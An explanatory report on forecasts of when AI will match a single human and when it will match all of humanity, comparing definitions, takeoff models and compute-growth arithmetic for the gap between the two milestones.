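# When AI Will Match Any Single Human, and When It Will Match All of Humanity: The Forecasts and Their Record

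## What the two milestones are and how they are defined

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the year in which machines will reach the level of a human being. Some forecasters add a later year in which machines will match all human beings together. A system that can do whatever one person can do needs a broad range of abilities, including writing, calculating, planning and picking up an unfamiliar job. A system that matches humanity also has to equal what eight billion people achieve by dividing up work, checking one another's results and building on them. Forecasters' estimates of the time between the two milestones range from about a year to several decades, partly because they define the milestones differently.

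Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave dates for both milestones in a single answer on 22 January 2026. He was speaking with Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In the transcript (World Economic Forum, 2026), Musk says that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. He expects AI to be smarter than all of humanity collectively by about 2030 or 2031, roughly three to five years later.

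Musk offered no test for either milestone. A machine might be smarter than any human at every task, or only on average across many tasks. Humanity's collective ability is even harder to define, since nobody has ever set all of humanity to work on one problem. Several writers have tried to define both milestones more exactly, but their definitions differ so much that you can't tell from the years two people name whether they expect the same machine.

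### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays Go. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far above human level across nearly all of those tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Authors define AGI and ASI differently, so this report uses plainer names for Musk's two points. The single-human level is the point at which AI can do any task an individual human can do. The all-humanity level is the later point at which AI matches what all humans can do together. The gap is the calendar time between the two.

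In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. Their working definition is a system that can perform most economically valuable work, across a wide range of domains, at or above human level. To show how much the definition affects the forecast date, they cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

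When forecasters name a year, they usually mean their median, the year by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. A median of 2040 therefore leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later or, in some people's forecasts, never. In a survey, "median" can also mean the middle answer when all the estimates are put in order.

A conditional forecast depends on a stated assumption. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2045. Their median is 2045 if we assume AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the probability is only 30% by 2045 and doesn't reach 50% until much later. Forecasts of the gap between the two milestones are nearly always conditional, because they start from the point when AI matches a single human and so assume it reaches that level.

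Subtracting one median from another can be a mistake for the same reason. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely. In the first, AI reaches the single-human level in 2028 and the all-humanity level in 2029. The dates are 2035 and 2055 in the second, and 2060 and 2062 in the third. The forecaster's median dates for the two levels are 2035 and 2055, which are twenty years apart. But the gaps in the three futures are one, twenty and two years, so the median gap is two years.

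### The single-human level: which human?

The lowest bar in common use is the median person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This bar comes from the "Competent AGI" level of a five-level AGI scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2024. The highest level of that scale is a system that outperforms individual experts.

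The median person is an awkward standard for skilled work, because most people have almost no practice at most skilled tasks. The median adult cannot write software or read an X-ray, so a program could do both better than that adult and still be of no use to a hospital. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Ngo (2023) therefore compares AI with experts. He considers beating "most humans" at coding or chess neither well defined nor relevant.

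The highest bar is to match the best person at each task, and a machine that clears it is more capable than any individual. If the world had only two people and two skills, Ada might score 9 for mathematics and 3 for writing, while Ben scores 4 and 8. A system that matches the best person at each task would score 9 and 8. It would tie with Ada at mathematics and with Ben at writing, but be more capable overall than either of them. With eight billion people and thousands of skills, the system's lead over any one person is much larger, because nobody is the best chess player, the best surgeon and the best translator from Korean.

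People easily confuse this with the weaker claim that a system beats any one person overall. A system that scores 7 at both skills totals 14, against 12 each for Ada and Ben, so it beats either of them even though Ada is still better at mathematics and Ben at writing. Ngo had to clarify which claim he meant in one of his own predictions, that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing down effective multi-step plans. He meant any one human across many domains, not the best human in each. His example was business plans, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey. Musk's phrase "smarter than any human" fits both claims.

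Whichever human sets the standard, AI will reach it in some skills before others. Genewein and colleagues note that current models already surpass people in many respects but are not general enough. The first AGI, even by the median-person standard, will therefore be superhuman at many tasks when it appears. The date of the single-human milestone thus depends on the last few skills AI acquires and hardly at all on its average ability. Genewein and colleagues add that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between what they call AGI and what they call ASI. A forecaster with a demanding definition could therefore call a machine AGI when someone else would call it an early superintelligence.

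### The all-humanity level: a sum, a team or an economy

Forecasters compare machines with humanity in at least three ways, and the results can be far apart.

The simplest way to define the all-humanity milestone is to add up labour. If one running copy of a system does the work of one skilled person, AI matches humanity when the number of copies, adjusted for their speed, reaches eight billion. Under this definition, going from the single-human level to the all-humanity level takes only more chips and electricity, not greater ability, because software can be copied perfectly. Genewein and colleagues list copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, because an operator can duplicate an AI together with everything it has learned, start new copies when there is work and halt them afterwards.

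More workers do not always help, though. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) expects large numbers of minds to do best on problems that split into pieces people can work on in parallel and check separately. Some problems do not split this way. Bostrom doubts, for example, that any number of mediocre writers could together have produced the equal of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

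This suggests a comparison with the best that people could achieve as a team. Genewein and colleagues use "human collectives" to mean a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population, whose result may come from its best member or from a subgroup of the ideal size. Nobody has ever coordinated humanity this way, so the bar is hypothetical and higher than what people have achieved together.

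A system can pass the team comparison and fail the labour count, or the reverse. Eight billion copies of a system as capable as the median person would supply as much labour as humanity, but might still fail to find a proof that a few hundred mathematicians could find. A system that could outthink any possible team might need so much hardware that the world could run only ten thousand copies, which would supply far less labour than humanity does.

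Another reading uses economic output. At Davos, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said that economic output is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots. He talks about robots because so much human work is physical. Someone has to build the robots, power them, sell them and get permission to use them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from how widely people deploy it, and they note that the survey's date for full automation of labour depends on both. An AI could be better at research than any group of scientists on Earth and still account for one per cent of world output. Of the three readings, economic output is probably the easiest to observe, but its date depends the most on things other than AI.

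### Baselines and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom drew the two milestones as horizontal lines on a graph of the best AI system's capability over time. *Superintelligence 6*, a post summarising the chapter for an online reading group, describes how the curve passes them. The lower line, the human baseline, is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries, which makes it close to a median-person bar. A system reaches the upper line, the civilisation baseline, when it alone equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Strong superintelligence is a level vastly above that.

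Takeoff, in this scheme, starts at the human baseline and ends at strong superintelligence. It therefore takes longer than the gap, which is over once the curve crosses the civilisation baseline. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration:

- A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. People have no time to deliberate, and the outcome depends on what they prepared in advance.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years, enough to react with existing institutions but not to design and build new ones.
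- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so that governments can try different approaches one after another.

By this sorting a gap of one to three years belongs to a moderate takeoff, although people in the field today often speak of such a gap as fast. A gap of several decades belongs to a slow one. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. His reasoning starts from an equation that is close to a definition:

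rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom argued that when AI nears human level, it will attract more money and talent, which will raise optimisation power. Recalcitrance may well stay the same or fall, for instance because developers can buy more hardware or let the system read what humans have written. At some point AI passes what he calls the crossover, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next.

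The argument depends heavily on the crossover, which may be a long way off. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too small to notice. The post says the most controversial assumption is that, before the crossover, a high ratio of effort to difficulty either brings explosive growth or means that the crossover is near. One participant in the discussion adds that the effort behind particular technologies often rises without any single project coming to rival the rest of the world. These points don't refute Bostrom, who offered his equation as a qualitative one, but the chapter gives no numbers for calculating a gap.

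### Counting people and time

Ngo defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t to finish. A one-second AGI outperforms them at snap judgements, and a one-year AGI at basically everything. He extends the definition to groups with the (t,n)-AGI, which outperforms any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. He writes that when he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI in mind.

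Multiplying t by n gives the total human work that the machine is compared with. In the table, the sample tasks for one person are Ngo's, and the row for a company is an added illustration. The row for 20,000 people puts the DeepMind definition of ASI in Ngo's notation.

| Time t | People n | Total human work | What the system has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 1 second | A snap answer: a trivia question, whether a sentence is grammatical |
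| 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour | An exam, a short article, a diagnosis or legal opinion |
| 1 day | 1 | 1 day | An insightful essay, the review of a scientific paper, a new app |
| 1 month | 1 | 1 month | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system |
| 1 year | 1 | 1 person-year | Nearly everything that one expert can do |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,000 person-years | A year's output of a mid-sized company |
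| 10 years | 20,000 | 200,000 person-years | Roughly the bar for ASI in Genewein and colleagues |
| 1 year | 8 billion | 8 billion person-years | A joint effort by everyone alive: what Ngo means by superintelligence |

The rows for one person are a little harder to meet than plain t-AGI, because the system has to beat any one person, not just most experts. Ngo doubts that the exact expert threshold makes much difference.

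He also predicts that, for any t, the first 100t-AGI will be much better than any human at tasks that take time t. If he is right, the first system to equal experts at year-long projects will be much better than any person at tasks that take up to three or four days, a hundredth of a year. The unevenness described earlier would then also appear across tasks of different lengths.

Readers of Ngo's post raised two objections that matter for the single-human level. One was that some things take a person more than a year, such as learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon. An AI that could do every existing job but could not learn a new one would still leave humans with a role. Ngo's post contains a partial answer, which is that long projects can almost always be broken into subtasks that do not need the full context. He gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example.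 But learning a field may not break up this way, because the later parts build on understanding gained in the earlier ones.

The other objection was that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for AI. One reader compared summarising an enormous book with doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor, each of which may take a person a month. He thought language models could soon do the summary but would never be able to do the research. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected less of a gap between them than one would think without his framework. So t orders tasks only roughly, and a system may be a one-month AGI in one field and a one-hour AGI in another.

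The last two rows of the table give two serious definitions of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that differ widely. Genewein and colleagues require ASI to exceed the performance of large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A system such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go, does not count. As a concrete minimum, they suggest imagining a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010. A group that size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also be at least ten times faster, finishing within a year what takes the experts a decade.

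If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the eight billion people in Ngo's version do 40,000 times as much work in one year as the DeepMind group does in ten. But ten years leave more time for steps that have to happen in order, such as running an experiment, waiting for the result and designing the next one, and adding people can't make up for that time. A forecaster who thinks science advances mainly through long sequences of steps should therefore regard the DeepMind bar as close to Ngo's, or even above it for some problems, while one who thinks most work divides well will regard Ngo's as far higher.

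Genewein and colleagues do not try to define their thresholds precisely, because for their purposes it is enough that AGI and ASI lie far apart on a continuum of intelligence. They model this continuum loosely on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can compute the score in practice.

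Ngo sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He expects that once a system can do a task at all, it will almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. This simplification is reasonable for the single-human level, but not for the all-humanity level if one measures that by total labour, which depends on how many copies run.

### Superintelligence measured against individuals

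Many forecasts of the time "from AGI to ASI" define ASI by comparison with individual people, so they do not cover when AI will match all of humanity. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes, also used an individual comparison in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Morris and colleagues define the top level of their scale relative to individual experts, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures superintelligence against the best individual humans.

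Suppose someone expects AGI in 2030 and ASI in 2031, and by ASI means a system far better than the best human at every cognitive task. That one-year difference is often, but not always, a lower limit on the gap between matching any single human and matching all of humanity. A team can always rely on its best member, so a machine that beats every team must also beat every individual, but the reverse does not hold.

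The order of the two milestones is less clear when the definition requires AI to be "far better" than the best human. On a task where extra people add little, such as choosing a chess move, all of humanity may do hardly better than the champion. A machine could match all of humanity at that task and still not be far better than the best individual. And if the measure is total labour, eight billion copies of a merely expert system might be running before any system is far better than the best people. This forecast gives only the year by which its author expects AI to be far better than the best humans. Estimating the gap between the milestones requires further assumptions about how many copies will run and how much teams add to individuals.

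### A bar that moves

People with better tools can do more, so any comparison with "humans" shifts as technology improves. An engineer with a computer, for example, outperforms the same engineer with a slide rule. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans could hypothetically reach ASI level on any task by first inventing ASI and then using it to solve the task. If the comparison allowed this, no machine could ever surpass humans.

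The common way to keep the target from moving is to compare AI with humans as of a fixed date. Bostrom uses 2014 for both of his baselines. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the median performance of today's individuals. They give the experts in their ASI comparison only the technology and culture of 2010, because ten years from that starting point would not be enough to build ASI first. With a fixed baseline, however, AI could pass it while real organisations, whose staff use AI every day, still perform better than AI alone.

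Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition, called "human obsolescence", in which the humans can work with the machine. By this standard, a system counts as ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. The test has to be equality because a sensible team can always leave the work to the machine, so the machine alone can match the team but not outperform it.

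The authors reject this definition for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, potentially considerably higher if people can keep using AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. It also invites the misunderstanding that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer add any cognitive work to a powerful ASI, they would still be needed to use it for things that people find worthwhile.

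The length of the gap between the two milestones depends on whether the humans in the comparison may use AI. If they are limited to what humanity could do in 2010 and AI keeps improving, AI will pass them at some point. If they may use AI, it reaches the all-humanity level only when they have nothing left to contribute, which could be years later, or never if human judgement retains some value. Musk did not say at Davos whether he expects AI to surpass today's humanity by 2030 or 2031, or a humanity that works with the AI of that time.

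## From one human-equivalent to eight billion: the argument from computing power

The simplest argument for a short gap between matching one person and matching all of humanity is based on computing power. If total labour is the measure, then once one AI system can do the work of one skilled person, reaching the all-humanity level depends largely on how many such systems can run at once. That number depends on how much computing power there is and how much each system needs. Both have changed so quickly over the past decade that, if the trends continue, going from one person's labour to everyone's would take only a few years.

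A human-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does the work of one skilled person, so a copy that works ten times as fast as that person counts as ten. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has described a large population of such copies as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A country of ten million human-equivalents would have to grow 800-fold to supply as much labour as eight billion people.

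### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which increase as computers become faster or more numerous. AI can take in and put out information faster than people can, and current language models read several books in seconds. More computing also speeds up thinking, by running each chain of steps faster or running more chains in parallel. An AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's. AIs can also move from one machine to another, be copied perfectly, and share their experience.

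The gap could depend a great deal on how AIs share what they learn. People share what they learn through speech and writing, which is slow and loses much of the detail, while copies of the same AI can directly pool the numerical adjustments each has made in training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that today's models lack the human ability to learn on the job. If this were solved, he argued, copies would take up different jobs all over the economy and combine what they learned, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might then become a superintelligence quite rapidly without any further progress in algorithms. In a reply, Ryan Greenblatt found this reasonable but noted that it might take longer if learning efficiently from few examples requires a lot of computing.

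Copying also helps when a project depends on one person with special knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, notes that a team of AIs could clone that member. It estimates that such advantages, along with better communication and the absence of fatigue, might make AIs several times more productive than equally intelligent people. An AI that counts as one human-equivalent by raw labour may therefore do the work of more than one person.

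### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm needs a third of the computing for the same result, a data centre that adopts it can do as much as three data centres did before. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends, each of which has lasted for about a decade or longer:

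- Hardware improves, so that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year.
- Investment in computing hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.
- Algorithms improve, so that a fixed level of performance takes about a third as much computing each year.

Multiplying the three annual growth factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down to 10 times a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Someone who can run one copy of an AI today could then run 10 billion copies, more than the world's eight billion people.

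The factor for algorithms is probably the hardest of the three to measure. The figure of 3 is based partly on image recognition, where researchers tracked how much less computing it takes to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of about 6 for modern AI models, which would raise the total to 22.5. That is close to the 25-fold yearly growth in the "AI population" that they quote from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Falling prices also suggest rapid progress. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But prices also depend on competition between sellers, so they may exaggerate how much less computing the work takes.

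These savings apply to a fixed level of ability. A user who always needs the newest and largest model doesn't get all of them, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to be common in competitive fields such as cyber-defence. Developers may also use the additional computing power for training and experiments, which leaves less for running copies.

Investment is the factor most likely to slow down, though for now it is growing faster than the assumed 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic had reached close to $40 billion a year. Four more years of fourfold growth would take its spending past $10 trillion a year, a little under a tenth of the world's current annual output. Patel argued in 2025 that the computing used to train the leading systems, which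 had been growing more than fourfold a year, could not keep growing at that rate beyond the end of the decade because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of national income.

Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if investment doesn't grow. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least 4 a year (1.5 × 3 = 4.5, again rounded down). Work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

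### How many human-equivalents there would be at the start

The growth rate applies to a starting number of workers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate this number for a single leading AI company in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (R&D is research and development.) They conclude that the company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands of researchers.

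Chan and colleagues count in tokens, the chunks of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that language models read and write. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. These figures count the working days of research that the computers supply in each calendar day. Fewer copies would be running at any one moment, because the computers run day and night.

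The estimate assumes, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, that an expert-level system will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If the first one needs a hundred times as much per working day, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 200,000.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used the same method in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), but estimated each number in the division in two ways. For the number of tokens, its researchers first estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models. Based on the computing GPT-5 needs per token, they calculated that this hardware could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Their second estimate, based on usage, was 20 trillion, from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each,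 plus a quarter more for business customers who connect their own software. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

They first estimated that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could supply about 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought, so they also used software tasks from METR, an organisation which tests the length of tasks AI can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the approaches, they estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

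An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI assumes the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and gets only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI. The method's weakness is that nobody knows the brain's computing power well, and software may need much more or much less computing power than a brain for the same task.

These numbers all describe what the hardware could supply if AI were able to do the work. Epoch AI counts workers only on tasks that AI can already do, and says that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees. Once AI can match any single human, that restriction no longer applies, by definition, so the counts are useful for estimating the gap between matching one human and matching all of humanity.

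### The gap in years

None of these sources works out the gap from its counts, so what follows is illustrative arithmetic on their inputs. If the number of human-equivalents grows by the same factor every year, then

years = ln(target / starting number) / ln(yearly growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the single-human level arrives with 10 million human-equivalents and the target is 8 billion. The number has to grow 800-fold. At 10 times a year, this takes ln(800) / ln(10) = 6.68 / 2.30, or about 2.9 years. The table gives the result for other starting numbers and growth rates.

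| Human-equivalents at the start | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 25× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8.1 years | 4.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 million | 6.5 years | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 million | 4.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 million | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |

Because growth is exponential, a tenfold error in the starting number changes the gap by only one year at tenfold annual growth and 1.7 years at fourfold. The growth rate matters at least as much, and it may depend on when the gap begins. A forecaster who expects the single-human level in 2028 can perhaps assume that investment will still be rising, but one who expects it in 2035 should probably use the column for fourfold growth, or a slower rate. Even the 3.9-year gap in the middle column requires annual investment in computing to rise about 36-fold.

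A later start would shorten the gap, because computers will keep multiplying while developers work towards the single-human level. The counts above use the hardware of roughly 2025. Starting from Epoch AI's 7 million human-equivalents in October 2025, tenfold growth a year would give 8 billion before the end of 2028, and fourfold growth a year would do so in late 2030. If a human-level system first appeared after those dates, and needed no more computing per working day than the estimates assume, there would be enough hardware for eight billion workers on the first day, and so no gap by this measure. The likely objection is that the first system to reach a new level of ability will be expensive to run, in which case the gap by labour count is mostly the time it takes to make that system cheap.

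The target can also be much smaller than eight billion. Many people are children or retired, and counting only the world's workforce shortens the gap by about four months at tenfold growth. Counting only researchers shortens it far more. If the world has roughly 10 million researchers, starting with 1 million human-equivalents leaves a gap of one year at tenfold growth and 1.7 years at fourfold growth. Starting with 10 million leaves no gap, and Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million is already twice the target. The target is smaller still for AI research alone. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies have around 10,000 staff in total, so even the brain-based count is ten times the target.

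### Dividing research among millions of workers

Everything so far concerns labour, and doubling labour does not always double output. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can double its output by doing the same thing twice. But *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two research teams that discover the same thing have produced only one discovery. More researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

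Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, illustrates this with a factory that makes robots and wants to produce each one faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. He argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can contribute, and that the usual growth models wrongly omit this limit.

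The faster the limit rises, the less it slows progress. If the tools improve at least as quickly as the workforce grows, all the new workers can contribute. If the tools improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the workers are developing, progress accelerates, but less than it would if every new worker could contribute. If the tools improve just enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not claim to know which case is right. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

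AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work together. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, in a fairly literal sense, so it would need fewer layers of management. Even with these advantages, there would be a limit on how many AIs can usefully work together.

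Being identical also has a disadvantage. Suppose a hundred researchers each have a 5% chance of thinking of the right approach to a problem. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If all hundred think alike, it is still 5%. Copies of a language model fall in between, since they give varied answers but share many biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He considers the lack of diversity a severe limitation today but expects developers to overcome it eventually, because they can alter artificial networks much more freely than human brains. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much uniform groups of AIs can benefit from working together.

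*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights come one after another and that adding more copies does not help produce them at all. This seems too strong as a general rule, since separate research groups do pursue rival ideas at the same time. The best reply to the argument is in the paper itself. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's chain of insights in less than four days, even if it had to reach them one at a time.

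The labour count treats a million workers at 100 times human speed as equal to 100 million at normal speed. The faster workers are far better for work that is hard to divide. But operators can't always choose speed over numbers, because a single chain of computations only gets faster with faster chips or better software.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

Engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a computer gains when only part of a job gets faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, then

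overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI does 40% of a project's work 90 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 65% faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise this to 67%, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Duraisamy concedes that this calculation is simplistic, since the bottlenecks may change as AI improves.

People can respond by moving to the tasks that machines cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this response in an economic model and derives the most research that is possible with unlimited computing:

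maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The formula applies when σ is below 1, so that tasks depend on one another. With 10,000 human researchers, 90% automation and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 10,000 / 0.1², or 1 million researchers, whether the company runs 10 million copies or 10 billion. At 99% automation it rises to 100 million. As σ approaches zero, so that tasks cannot replace one another, the ceiling at 90% automation falls to 100,000, the same tenfold limit as in Amdahl's law.

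In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones likewise finds that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. These can be measured in principle, but so far there is little data for the models. Chan and colleagues report that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

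This objection is weak when applied to the gap. If the single-human level means that AI can do any task a person can do, then α equals 1 and the ceiling disappears. Tasks that are hard to automate then delay the first milestone instead of lengthening the gap. They lengthen the gap only when a forecaster defines the first milestone less strictly, for instance as the median person's ability on most cognitive tasks, or excludes physical work from it.

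### Experiments, chips and electricity

Some delays remain even when AI can do everything that people can. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a line of research needed ten three-month runs, each designed using the results of the one before, it would take two and a half years no matter how many researchers worked on it. They mention possible ways around this, such as improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, but they don't know how far these can go. Experiments also need computing power, and running copies of an AI leaves fewer chips for them.

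Waits are often longer outside computing. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions take time and that researchers can't simulate new organisms precisely enough to do without real ones. They also describe a possible "abstraction barrier". A language model trained only on texts from before Isaac Newton, no matter how many, would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If AI can form new concepts only by testing them against the world, the pace of experiments may limit its progress.

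The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. *Intermediate Superintelligence* puts the possible advantage of a superintelligent AI over human researchers at between three and a thousand times. The advantage would be near the low end if each advance depends on a lot of routine work, and near the high end if people regularly miss breakthroughs that the existing data would support. On balance, Second Thoughts expected the period in which AI modestly exceeds people to last years, if not decades. That was a judgement from the GPT-4 era with no calculation behind it, but the wide range still fairly reflects how little anyone knows about the size of that advantage.

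Chips and power limit how many copies can run. Epoch AI's central estimate amounts to about 15 workers for each H100-equivalent, so eight billion workers would need some 550 million of these chips with 2025 technology. At a little over a kilowatt each, including cooling, the chips would draw around 600 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of the world's average electricity consumption. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same workforce would need about 20 million chips and 22 gigawatts. That is still an enormous project, but it is close enough to what companies already build that electricity alone doesn't defeat the argument unless algorithms stop improving.

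AI researchers disagree about these limits. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that limits on computing came up in 11 of its interviews. Some participants saw them as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Two participants instead thought AI would easily produce many ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. More copies would make that problem worse unless they were also good at checking ideas.

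### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for a slow transition. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as writing that the large economic and social effects of AI will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". Their argument mainly concerns what happens after a capability exists, so it applies far more to the economic reading of the all-humanity level than to the labour count.

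*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool. In the slides for a talk, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and points out that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. A company could have millions of copies of a capable model available while most hospitals, courts and construction firms carried on much as before. Electric motors are the standard historical parallel. Factories gained little from them until owners had rebuilt the production process around them, which took decades.

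Unlike electric motors, copies of a general AI at the single-human level could plan the factory's reorganisation, write the software and train the staff, since people can do all of these things. They could also work for new companies that have no old procedures to replace. But they could not force customers, regulators or courts to decide faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is weak evidence about the later pace, because exponential growth also looks slow at the beginning.

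The AI industry itself needs much less diffusion. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately. The resulting feedback may speed up the growth of effective compute. So millions of AI systems could be doing research inside a few companies long before the rest of the economy changes much. Someone who expects diffusion to take decades can therefore still accept a two-year gap by labour count.

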